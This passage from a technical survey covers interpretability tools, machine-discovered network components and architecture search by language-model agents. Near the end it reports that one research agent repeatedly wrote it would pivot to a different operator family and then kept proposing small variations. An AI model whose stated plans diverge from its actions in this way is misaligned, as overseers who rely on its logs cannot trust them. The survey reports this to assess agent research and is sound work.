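Structure shared with existing models most clearly reduces the software work. TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide describes writing an adapter as "mostly bookkeeping", because contributors can copy most of the decisions from existing adapters. That holds for models with recognisable attention and MLP layers. For a new kind of layer, someone must first decide which internal values to expose.

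### AI agents that port the tools

Language-model agents now do much of this bookkeeping. In April 2026, Larson was building a tool that would have Claude, Anthropic's model, draft an adapter from a model's name. TransformerLens' instructions for coding agents, *AGENTS.md*, now include a command for adding a model. An agent has finished only when a test confirms that the wrapped model gives the same output scores as the original and a separate verification run is complete. Agents also may not invent test counts or dismiss a numerical difference as rounding error without evidence. nnsight provides instructions for agents as well.

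One batch of changes to TransformerLens from around July 2026, which lists Claude Fable 5 as co-author, added adapters for more than 30 architectures, including a Mamba variant, two hybrids and the diffusion model Dream. The Dream adapter does not support text generation. The OLMo Hybrid adapter does not expose the internals of each recurrent layer, so researchers who want to patch the recurrent state have more work to do.

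The same batch contained a mistake in how TransformerLens handled one new architecture. TransformerLens can merge a model's normalisation scales into the neighbouring weights, which simplifies later analysis and normally leaves the output unchanged. The new architecture has extra normalisation steps that make this merge invalid. A tiny test model with random weights passed every check, but on a real model with six billion weights, the merge raised the loss from 2.34 to 10.87. The contributors then switched the merge off for that architecture.

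An agent can catch such errors by comparing its results with the original model's, which works for any architecture that runs. There is no equivalent reference for checking a proposed circuit or a label for a dictionary feature. Agents may therefore cut the wait for library support to days but shorten the wait for explanations much less.

Barez and colleagues describe AI agents that try to explain a model by choosing among probes, dictionaries, patching and editing, running them on the model and planning the next experiment from the result. Without human help, an agent could use a probe to find that a model's activations encode a person's gender, turn the probe into a steering vector and test whether the model uses that direction. But their survey also cites a 2026 comparison in which current tools for reading activations gave such agents no clear advantage over prompting the model and studying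 its answers.

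## Machine-discovered parts already inside transformers

Llama, OLMo and many other language models use an activation function that an automated search found in 2017. Interpretability researchers have therefore worked with a machine-discovered component for years, though they often treated it as a smoother version of ReLU. Later searches found squared ReLU, which some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models use, and Lion, an algorithm for training networks.

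### Swish and SwiGLU

In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) searched for a replacement for ReLU that takes one number and returns one number, so that it would fit into existing networks without other changes. They built candidates from a list of simple operations such as squares, sines and maxima. They tried every combination when there were few, and trained a small recurrent network to propose candidates when there were about a trillion. They scored each candidate by the accuracy of a small image classifier that used it.

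Complicated functions did consistently worse than simple ones. The search also turned up oddities such as $\cos(z) - z$, which beat ReLU on one of three larger classifiers and lost on the other two. The function they chose matched or beat ReLU on all three:

$$\text{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(\beta z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

When $\beta$ is 0, Swish is the straight line $z/2$, and when $\beta$ is very large, it is almost exactly ReLU. Most models set $\beta$ to 1, which makes the function dip below zero for negative inputs, to a minimum of about −0.28. The 2021 survey *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* describes Swish as the first activation function found by an automated search. But Elfwing and colleagues had already proposed the version with $\beta = 1$, now usually called SiLU, so the search was partly a rediscovery of human work.

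Swish reached language models through a layer that a person put together by hand. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, combined it with a gate, a second set of numbers that multiplies the first:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{in}}\,x\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. This layer, SwiGLU, has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the model the same size. The table gives each variant's prediction error on held-out text.

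| Activation | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 1.648 |
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU, a human design | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |

The improvement came from the gate. Swish alone did no better than ReLU, and a gate with no activation function beat every ungated version. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports the same pattern, and in its results Swish alone exactly tied the standard transformer. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gate's success and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the reasons poorly understood and looks for them in how gates affect training.

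Llama and OLMo use SwiGLU, and Gemma uses the version with GELU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes that the dense Qwen3 models use SwiGLU too.

### Two input directions and two signs

An ordinary ReLU neuron has one input direction, and its activation is never negative. A SwiGLU neuron has two input directions, and its activation is

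$$a(x) = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x).$$

The neuron then adds $a(x)\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. Some example values show what can happen:

| $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ | $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 |

The same neuron can add or subtract its output vector, depending on the text. An analyst who collects only the texts with the highest activations will miss the cases where the neuron subtracts. Estimates of how many neurons have one main function therefore count positive and negative activations separately. The sign alone has no meaning, because reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ gives a neuron that behaves identically.

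*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies the neurons of 12 gated models without running the models on any text. It uses the angles between each neuron's two input vectors and its output vector. A neuron strengthens something already in the residual stream if its output vector points roughly the same way as $w_{\text{in}}$, one of the input vectors, and weakens it if the output vector points the opposite way.

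In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of all neurons write in a direction close to one they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80% of these belong to a single type, in which $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ are similar and the gate reads a different direction. For example, such a neuron could strengthen a prediction of "review", but only when the gate detects that a verb should come next. In all 12 models, strengthening was common in the early-middle layers, and the last layers tended towards weakening.

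The two input vectors are usually almost at right angles, but they can still detect the same concept, as Gerstner and Schütze found in several neurons. Suppose a concept lies along (1, 1), the gate's input vector is (1, 0) and the other input vector is (0, 1). Each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the concept, although they are at right angles to each other. A strong positive activation needs both coordinates to be positive, so the neuron is more selective than one that depends on a single coordinate. In OLMo-7B, one neuron checks for "well" in this way and is most active after "Oh".

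Swish's small dip below zero can also change what a neuron does. Another OLMo neuron usually removes "again" from the predictions. On the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, its gate value is slightly negative. Swish returns a small negative number instead of zero, which reverses the sign of the neuron's output, so the neuron reinforces "again". A ReLU gate would have output zero. Earlier researchers often assumed that functions like Swish and GELU are essentially ReLU, and Gerstner and Schütze believe they are the first to show that the negative values can play an important role.

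Gating also limited which findings carried over from older models. In GPT-2, which has no gates, Gurnee and colleagues had found that neurons that weaken what they detect appear mostly in early layers, but in the gated models such neurons appear mostly in late layers. However, Gerstner and Schütze chose their case studies from last-layer neurons that they expected to be interpretable, and they did not remove any neurons to test what the different types do. Most neurons in the Llama model also write in a direction unlike either of the two they read, and the classification is much less informative about those neurons.

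### Removing the activation function

A gate with no activation function makes the layer much easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied this version, called a bilinear layer. Every output is then a sum of products of two inputs. For any output direction, an analyst can collect the weights of these products in a symmetric matrix $Q$ and split it into eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

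$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

The formula is exact, and it involves no text. Take a single neuron whose gate reads $x_1$ and whose input reads $x_2$. Its activation is

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2 .$$

If $x_1$ is 2 and $x_2$ is 0, the two terms cancel. If both are 2, the result is 4. The neuron works like an AND gate, and the decomposition shows this as one positive and one negative term of equal size.

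Pearce and colleagues found nearly this structure in a language model with about 33 million weights, trained on children's stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good". It needs both a sign of negation and a leaning towards negative words as inputs. Two eigenvalues of its matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, and an approximation using only those two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. They picked this circuit because it was clear, but in models of up to 335 million weights, two terms also gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only tokens where the feature was active.

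In a deep model, the method can't rely on the weights alone, because the analyst still needs meaningful output directions. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, which learn from text.

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU layers. With equal training data, a small model's loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Because Swish becomes a straight line when $\beta$ is 0, the researchers could also convert an existing model. They gradually lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, and trained it on 400 million tokens in total. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept SwiGLU. They tried only one schedule, so a better one might narrow the gap.

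This approach changes the model to suit the tool. Pearce and colleagues also solved an interpretability puzzle about an image classifier with a hidden rule, without the dataset or the hint that earlier solvers had needed. But they had to train a bilinear classifier on the same task, because their method doesn't work on the original classifier.

### Squared ReLU

The search in *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) had much more freedom. It could rewrite a transformer's whole repeating block as a program made of basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Most programs it could write were useless, and 78% of random programs as long as a transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The researchers therefore started from copies of the transformer, mutated them and kept the ones that predicted text best after training with a fixed amount of compute.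 After about 25,000 candidates, they arrived at a model named Primer. In a test with 537 million weights, it matched the original T5 transformer with about a quarter of the compute.

Most of the improvement came from two changes. One added a short convolution to attention, and the other squared the output of ReLU in the MLP. Squared ReLU is a gated neuron whose two input directions are the same:

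$$\max(z, 0)^2 = \max(z, 0)\cdot z .$$

Squared ReLU avoids both complications of SwiGLU because each neuron has one input direction and its activation is never negative. It also outperformed the gated versions in tests by So and colleagues. Their search selected only for efficiency, but it found a part that should be easier to interpret than SwiGLU, which most models now use.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the model uses squared ReLU in its mixture-of-experts layers. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA built the newer Lightning model from Nano's trained weights, so Lightning should use squared ReLU too.

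### Lion

Like Adam, Lion determines how the weights change during training, but it leaves no component in the finished model. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found it by evolving short programs, starting from AdamW, a version of Adam that also pulls every weight towards zero. The search used about 3,000 days of processor time on Google's second-generation AI chips.

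The winning program was messy. Even after software had deleted every line that didn't affect the result, it took an arcsine of the gradient and computed a hyperbolic cosine that the next step overwrote. The researchers removed both. They also noticed that the program updated its running average of gradients in two odd steps. With $g$ for the gradient, $v$ for the old average and rounded constants, the steps were

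$$m = 0.1g + 0.9v, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = -0.1g + 1.1m = 0.01g + 0.99v .$$

The two steps amount to one ordinary average. Writing $m$ for that average from here on, the final rule changes each weight $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\big(\text{sign}(0.9m + 0.1g) + \lambda w\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the pull towards zero. Google put Lion to work in the model that predicts clicks on its search ads. Its advantage over older algorithms was smaller for language, and on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens it made no difference to perplexity.

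Nobody designed Lion to solve a particular mathematical problem, but eight months later *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that it minimises the loss while keeping every weight between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. The bounds follow from the update rule. If $\lambda$ is 10 and a weight is 0.3, the pull towards zero is 3, while the sign term is at most 1, so the weight shrinks whatever the gradient is. The two terms can balance only at 0.1 or below. When Chen, Liu and colleagues trained a small image classifier with this setting, all its weights were within ±0.1 after about 200 steps.

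The full proof needed a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only fall as training proceeds, which the researchers found partly by guesswork. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows that their theory also covers Muon, the human-designed algorithm that Park and colleagues used to train a model without outlier coordinates. With weight decay, Muon limits how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. A separate evolutionary search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also arrived at sign-based updates, which is some evidence that Lion's use of signs was not just luck.

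The theory describes only the limits that training with Lion places on a model's weights, so it doesn't explain what the model has learned.

### Why these parts were an easy case

Swish, squared ReLU and Lion didn't stop any interpretability tool from working. Each replaced something already in the design, fits in a line or two of code, and left the residual stream, attention weights and MLP neurons in place. Even so, Gerstner and Schütze published their classification of gated neurons five years after SwiGLU appeared. Much of the difficulty came from the gate, which a person had added, so how a part changes the structure matters more for a tool than who proposed it.

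People also did much of the work that made these parts readable. Ramachandran and colleagues limited their search to functions of a single number. Chen, Liang and colleagues rewrote Lion by hand, and So and colleagues dropped several of Primer's changes, including one that multiplied hidden values by −1.12 for no apparent benefit. An automated process that adopted its selected designs without editing them would keep such operations. But it could include its own clean-up, as the Lion search partly did, and a useless multiplication is not hard to remove.

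The complete Primer block is a better preview of whole layers redesigned by language-model agents. Its convolution mixes each token's query, key and value with those of the two tokens before it, so a large attention weight no longer shows that a head read from one particular token, a problem also seen in Mamba. The convolution could also change which circuits form, as Mamba's convolution does. It can perform the function of the first of the two attention heads behind induction, so an analyst who searched Primer for that head might not find it.

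## Architecture search by language-model agents

The search that produced Primer mutated programs at random and kept the ones that trained well. Like a human researcher, a language-model agent can read papers and earlier results, write a new layer in Python, and explain in English why the layer should help. Primer's mutations came with no such explanation. How much the explanation helps someone studying the design depends on whether it is correct and whether the design's parts are familiar.

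### The ASI-ARCH loop

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a group of agents that redesigned DeltaNet. DeltaNet is a linear-attention layer that uses the delta rule but lacks the decay in Gated DeltaNet. The agents ran mainly on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1.

In each round, a researcher agent receives one of the ten best designs so far to modify, four others from further down the ranking, and a few entries from a library that summarizes about 100 papers on linear attention. The agent rewrites the layer's code and adds a short explanation of the change, called a motivation. A language model then compares this motivation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects superficial variants. Another check looks for errors in the code, such as giving the layer access to later tokens, which include the ones the model is trained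 to predict.

An engineer agent trains a small version of the new design, with 20 million weights, on a billion tokens. If the run crashes, a debugging agent reads the error log and repairs the code. The system stops any run that is more than twice as slow as DeltaNet. It also discards a design whose loss ends more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a large gain probably means the model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. An analyst agent then compares the result with those of the design's parent and siblings and records lessons for later rounds.

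The ranking depends on a fitness score with three equal parts:

$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{judge}\big].$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and in benchmark scores. The function $\sigma$ maps each to a value between 0 and 1, so that one extreme result can't determine the ranking. The last term is a single score that a language-model judge gives each design for its complexity, computational efficiency, elegance and novelty.

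Readability therefore has a small effect on a design's fitness. The judge marks each design from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet set at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10, and the system rescales the marks to between 0 and 1. Raising a design's mark from 5 to 8 adds 0.11 to its fitness. The judge's influence grew during the search, because $\sigma$ flattens out once designs are well ahead of DeltaNet, while the marks kept rising throughout. Each design gets a single mark, so the rise could mean that the designs became simpler or just more novel.

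### From 1,773 experiments to five designs

The search ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet at the smallest size. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them with 340 million weights and selected 105 that still did better than the human-made baselines. They then trained five of these with 1.3 billion weights. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU hours.

The best of the five, FusionGatedFIRNet, averaged 52.01 on 14 accuracy tests, 0.97 points more than DeltaNet. Mamba-2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. The weakest of the five beat DeltaNet by 0.07 points.

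These differences are small. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet, although people had designed it as an improvement, and most of that gap came from a single test of yes-or-no questions. The five AI designs also gained less on tests that weren't used in the search (0.29 points on average) than on tests that were (0.77). FusionGatedFIRNet's lower perplexity on Wikipedia text (15.8, against DeltaNet's 17.0) is better evidence that it is a stronger model.

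The five improved designs processed 18 to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet during training and needed 42 to 99% more memory at peak, because the agents mostly added parts.

### A design in plain words

DeltaNet carries information from earlier tokens in one way, through a state that it updates with the delta rule. PathGateFusionNet, another of the five, runs several paths side by side, and a router sets how much each path contributes for each token.

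The router works in two stages. It first divides the output between copying the token's own information straight through and using context. It then divides the context share among a short-range path, a long-range path and the original delta-rule memory. Suppose that it gives 20% to copying and 80% to context, and splits the context share into a half and two quarters. The result is

$$0.2\,c + 0.4\,s + 0.2\,l + 0.2\,d,$$

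where $c$ is the copy and $s$, $l$ and $d$ are the outputs of the short-range, long-range and delta-rule paths. The design also has a small extra path, and a gate on each head that scales what comes out.

Someone who knows linear attention could follow this description in a few minutes. An analyst could also print the router's shares for every token, a readout DeltaNet doesn't have, but would need to interpret them as cautiously as Mamba's hidden attention because a gate follows them. The shares also don't show which earlier token the information came from.

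PathGateFusionNet's trained weights might be harder to follow than DeltaNet's, because the same job could end up in several places. In the small Mamba models that Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained, a short convolution determined which of two algorithms the model learned. PathGateFusionNet has three paths for context, so two copies might learn the same lookup in different paths. This is a guess, but training a few copies with different random seeds would test it.

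The other four designs are variations on the same idea. FusionGatedFIRNet gives every path its own gate between 0 and 1. The weights need not sum to one, so raising one path's weight doesn't require lowering another's. HierGateNet first chooses between local and global paths, and guarantees each important path a minimum share so training can't shut it off.

### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues had a language model trace each component of each design to one of three sources:

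| Source of the idea | All designs | The 105 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Lessons from the search's own experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original | 10.1% | 6.6% |

Original ideas were rarer among the designs that worked, and lessons from earlier experiments were more common. The direction of these differences is informative, but the exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend on one model's judgement of what counts as original.

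A count of the components that the agents mentioned in their motivations also shows that the selected designs mostly used gates and convolutions and seldom used anything exotic. When a proposal resembled earlier ones, Xu and colleagues prompted the agent again, suggesting that it look to quantum theory, topology or neuroscience for something fundamentally different. Mechanisms inspired by physics did appear during the search, but rarely in the selected designs.

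The system also summarized what it had learned as general rules about routing, gating and stability, and applied them to other recurrent models. At 340 million parameters, the average score rose by 2.05 points for GLA, but by only 0.35 for Mamba-2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. A person can read such rules and try them on a new model without studying any of the 105 designs.

A single agent working on image models was no more inventive. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 69.67% to 96.59%. About 80% of that gain came from the agent's first change, adding the MLP that transformers normally have after each attention layer.

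Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the agent selected and adapted ideas from the literature rather than inventing them. It departed from standard practice once, when it found that one attention head did better than several. The model's attention worked between channels of the image instead of between positions. Researchers had already reached a similar conclusion about this kind of attention, but the agent had not read their work beforehand.

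### What the agents may change

People set the limits of all these searches, and some of those limits matter more for interpretability than anything the agents chose. ASI-ARCH's agents had to keep the layer's inputs and outputs, its width and its number of heads. They also had to keep its computation from growing with the square of the text's length, which ruled out ordinary softmax attention over the whole text. ASI-ARCH's designs have no full attention patterns to display because of this rule, not because the agents found attention unnecessary.

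Genesys, a system presented in *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025), gives its agents more freedom. They can rewrite the entire block that a language model repeats in every layer, including attention and the MLP. The system represents a block as a tree of named units. An agent usually replaces one unit of an existing design, sometimes combines units from two designs, and occasionally writes a block from scratch. The search began with five human designs, including a GPT-style transformer, Mamba-2 and RWKV. Genesys first compares the agents' designs as models with 14 million weights, then advances fewer and fewer of them to each larger size, up to 350 million. A total of 1,062 designs completed training at at least one size.

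A Genesys block takes in one vector for each token and must return vectors of the same size, without using later tokens. This rule allows a residual stream but doesn't require one. A block that overwrote its input instead of adding to it would have the right shape, and none of the automatic checks that Cheng and colleagues list tests for the addition. But deep networks are harder to train without that addition, and one of the checks rejects blocks that train badly. The need for stable training may therefore do more to preserve the residual stream than the formal rule does.

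*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems. In AIRA-Compose, agents search for arrangements of basic building blocks using models with only millions of weights, and the researchers scale up the best ones. This produced 14 architectures, some based on the transformer and others hybrids of transformer and Mamba layers. With a billion weights, the best transformer-based model improved accuracy over Llama 3.2 by 2.4%, and the best hybrid by 3.8%. In AIRA-Design, agents write new attention mechanisms. On two tests with long inputs, their designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best results from human-designed models.

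Today's interpretability tools should work about as well on an AIRA-Compose hybrid as on human-made hybrids, since both combine the same kinds of layer, though in a different order. An analyst would have to read the code of a new AIRA-Design attention mechanism to find out whether it computes explicit weights between tokens.

| Search | What the agents may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
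| ASI-ARCH | The code of one DeltaNet layer | The layer's inputs, outputs, width and number of heads; a limit on how cost grows with length |
| Genesys | The whole repeated block | The stack of blocks, equal input and output sizes, no use of later tokens |
| AIRA-Compose | The arrangement of building blocks | The kinds of building block |
| AIRA-Design | The attention mechanism and the training script | The tests, and a time limit for training in one of them |
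| Safdar and Saadeldin | Most of an image model and its training settings | Attention only between channels; limits on size and computing |

Other searches have similar limits. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) lets agents redesign a recurrent layer but fixes the model's depth, residual stream width and MLP layers. The agents in *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) can propose new models only within a set number of weights and with fixed inputs and outputs.

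Researchers have practical reasons for these limits. A new layer with the same inputs and outputs fits into existing training code, and a fair comparison requires keeping everything else the same. The limits also preserve much of what interpretability tools use. A search that replaces only the layer that mixes tokens leaves the surrounding residual stream and MLP layers in place. Future searches don't have to keep these limits, and Safdar and Saadeldin found that their agent edited code more often when they gave it more freedom. In the first phase, 5% of its experiments changed the code and the rest only adjusted settings. After they gave it access to research papers and explicit permission to edit code, the share rose to 76%.

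AIRA comes from Meta. Pepe and colleagues describe research models with at most three billion weights, and their results are not evidence that agents designed any part of a model Meta has released.

### How readable the designs are

Cheng and colleagues come closest to measuring readability. The main part of a Genesys design averaged 181 lines of code, compared with 220 for the human-written designs in the system's library. When the researchers asked a language model for a complete block, it wrote about 50 lines, often for a trivial network. However, length is a poor guide to how hard code is to understand, and they leave whether people can understand the designs to future work.

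The paper describes its five best designs in words adapted from the agents' own documents. HMamba is easy to picture because it uses two Mamba layers where the original has one and organises their states in a hierarchy. VQH is harder to picture. It compresses its memory with vector quantisation, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, and adds selective gates and a hierarchical memory "to enhance contextual understanding". The quoted phrase gives the intended benefit but doesn't explain what the memory does.

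The benchmark results show little about which parts of a Genesys design helped, because even the best design barely beat the GPT-style transformer on average. That design, a transformer with a modified attention layer, averaged 61.81 against 61.78. Genesys designs beat all five human designs on six of nine tests, but those six wins were spread over five different designs.

### Stated reasons and real causes

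An agent can give a clear reason for a design and still be wrong about why it works. For example, an agent might add a router and a convolution to a layer and credit the router for an improvement that came entirely from the convolution. People make this mistake too, and sometimes they have no explanation at all, as Shazeer admitted about gated MLPs.

Xu and colleagues added to the risk by telling ASI-ARCH's researcher agent to write the code first and "only then" the motivation, so the motivation may be a justification after the fact. The novelty check and the count of popular components relied on these motivations, not the code.

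The analyst agent partly corrects for this. It is prompted to check whether the code does what the motivation describes, and it compares each design with closely related ones. If two designs differ only in their router, the difference in their scores is some evidence of what the router does. Xu and colleagues describe this as approximating an ablation study, in which researchers remove one part at a time and retrain. But related designs often differ in several ways at once, and at 20 million weights, chance can easily account for a small difference in scores.

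A real ablation would take little compute at that size. The exploration stage used about 10,000 GPU hours for 1,773 experiments, or less than six GPU hours each. Removing four parts, one at a time, from each of the 105 selected designs would take 420 runs and about 2,400 GPU hours, about a quarter of what the exploration stage used. These ablations could reveal a good deal about why the designs work, even without better interpretability tools.

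Another option is to make the agent state its hypotheses in advance. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) describes a system for image recognition whose prompt requires hypotheses about why each design should work, each with a result that would disprove it. The prompt allows at most two new hypotheses per design. A failed prediction then counts against the explanation even if the design scores well.

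Safdar and Saadeldin's workflow went further by allowing only one change per experiment. The agent recorded its reason, the papers it relied on, the exact change and the result, and each accepted change became a separate version of the code. After a success, the agent nearly always ran a follow-up experiment to isolate the new part's contribution, without being told to. Readers can therefore see that the MLP contributed 21.4 points and a later switch to SwiGLU only 0.12.

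Even this careful log did not reliably show what the agent would do next. Late in the project, on a larger image dataset, the agent repeatedly wrote that its current approach had stopped improving results and that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family". Each time, it then proposed another small variation on the same design.

Some of its findings also failed to carry over to a harder dataset and a model almost four times the size. Two training techniques that had hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10 now helped, and a third that had helped now hurt. These were training settings rather than parts of the architecture, and the dataset changed along with the model size. Still, the reversals are a reason to repeat an ablation at full size before using it to explain a large model, where each run takes far more than six GPU hours.

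## Which tools would apply to two AI-designed models

No one seems to have published an interpretability study of an architecture designed by AI agents. Researchers have studied machine-discovered parts such as Swish, but not a whole layer that an agent wrote. For now, the only way to judge whether today's tools would work on such a model is to reason from its equations and code.

Two designs from autumn 2026 are useful test cases because they differ so much. Context-First DeltaNet, from October, is a new recurrent layer inside an otherwise ordinary language model. In a November experiment, an agent wrote pieces of Python into networks while they were training.

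### The search behind Context-First DeltaNet

Liu and colleagues used 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile of about 2,000 words on one field, such as Bayesian filtering or cache design. In each of 80 turns, one agent proposed a change to the recurrent layer of Gated DeltaNet-2, gave a reason for it and named a result that would count against it. Two other agents reviewed the proposal without knowing who had written it, and another agent wrote the code. Agents whose recent designs had beaten the record got more turns, with a bonus for agents that had taken few. The process produced 63 trained models with about 150 million weights each.

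A design's score combined its improvements in predicting text, answering common-sense questions and retrieving facts from a long text. Unlike ASI-ARCH's score, it did not include a mark for elegance and complexity. The main pressure towards simple designs came from limits on training time and computation. A training step could take at most 1.2 times as long as the baseline's, and designs that needed more computation per token trained on fewer tokens.

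The winning design combined several agents' ideas. The linear-attention agent added a vector memory alongside the layer's matrix memory, following an earlier design called Parallax. Another agent let the layer learn a reference point for its keys, and the adaptive-filtering agent rescaled the updates to compensate. The next version updated the matrix before the vector. It predicted text better but did worse on common sense and retrieval, so an agent with a background in predictive representations reversed the order in turn 68. No later design scored higher.

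This history gives some evidence for why the order matters, though each version was trained only once. Of 41 designs that built on an earlier candidate and could be compared with it, only nine scored higher. The profiles may have helped, since the best design scored 1.04 in a search with them and 0.54 in one without, but that comparison also relies on single runs.

### Two memories and one error

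Each head in Gated DeltaNet-2 stores key-value pairs in a matrix $S$, and separate gates control what it erases and what it writes. Context-First DeltaNet adds a vector $m$. The matrix returns something different for each query, while the vector adds the same amount to every answer, a little like the intercept of a fitted line.

At each token the matrix first decays to $\bar S_t$. The layer then runs four steps:

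$$\delta_t = w_t \odot v_t - \left(\bar S_t^\top e_t + c\beta_t m_{t-1}\right)$$

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{c}{\kappa_t}\,\delta_t$$

$$\delta_t^{\text{rem}} = w_t \odot v_t - \left(\bar S_t^\top e_t + c\beta_t m_t\right)$$

$$S_t = \bar S_t + \frac{a_t}{\kappa_t}\left(\delta_t^{\text{rem}}\right)^\top$$

In the first step, the two memories together predict the token's value $v_t$, scaled by the write gate $w_t$, and $\delta_t$ is their error. The second step corrects the vector. The third recomputes the error, and the fourth corrects the matrix with whatever error remains. The address $a_t$ comes from the token's key, and $e_t$ is the same address after the erase gate, whose average is $\beta_t$. The number $c$ is a learned weight for the vector, and $\kappa_t$ adjusts for the learned reference point $\mu$. To produce its output, the head computes

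$$o_t = \frac{s\,S_t^\top(q_t - \mu) + c\,m_t}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad s = \sqrt{1-c^2},$$

where $q_t$ is the query and $d_k$, the length of a key, is 128.

Although the vector goes first, it takes a small share of each error. Substituting the second step into the third gives

$$\delta_t^{\text{rem}} = \left(1 - \frac{c^2\beta_t}{\kappa_t}\right)\delta_t .$$

The design starts $c^2$ at 1/128 and keeps it below 1/8. The vector therefore removes less than 1% of the error at the start of training and always leaves more than four-fifths of it for the matrix. But the vector has no decay of its own, so small corrections in the same direction can add up over a long text.

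Liu and colleagues also trained the design with 1.3 billion weights:

| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word (lower is better) | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions, % correct | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding a planted fact, % correct | 66.86 | 67.29 |
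| Retrieval from real documents, % correct | 32.52 | 33.41 |

The new design leads on every line, but less consistently than the averages suggest. One test of yes-or-no questions accounts for over 40% of the common-sense gain. Each model won six of the 14 conditions in the planted-fact average. In texts of about 4,000 tokens, Context-First DeltaNet scored 50.4 to the other model's 18.8 on one kind of planted fact, but 74.2 to its 89.2 on another. Nobody has explained that difference, and it would be a good first problem for an interpretability study of this model.

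### What the search left alone

The search changed only the recurrent layer, so the larger models keep a single residual stream, 2,304 numbers wide, and an MLP with 6,208 neurons in each of their 18 blocks. The recurrent layer still adds its output to the stream, so the logit lens, tuned lens, Jacobian lens, probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders should work. An analyst would have to fit them to these models, as Paulo and colleagues did for Mamba.

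Neuron analysis should also apply. At the smaller size, the reported total of 155 million weights is correct if every MLP has three matrices, as a gated MLP does. The MLP neurons would then have a privileged basis and could have positive or negative activations, as in Llama.

The new memory, a vector of 128 numbers, may be easier to study than the old one, a matrix of 16,384 numbers in each head. Young had to build a special autoencoder for matrix-shaped updates like those the old memory receives, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder or probe could read the vector directly. The vector's contribution to the stream is harder to isolate, because the layer normalises each head's combined output and applies a gate before writing it.

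An analyst could also steer the model by editing the vector, and could roughly estimate from the equations how long an edit would last. With $c^2$ at its starting value and $\beta$ at one half, later updates remove about 0.4% of the edit per token, so half of it remains after about 177 tokens. With $c^2$ at its upper limit, half remains after 11 tokens. Neither estimate includes the matrix's response to the edit.

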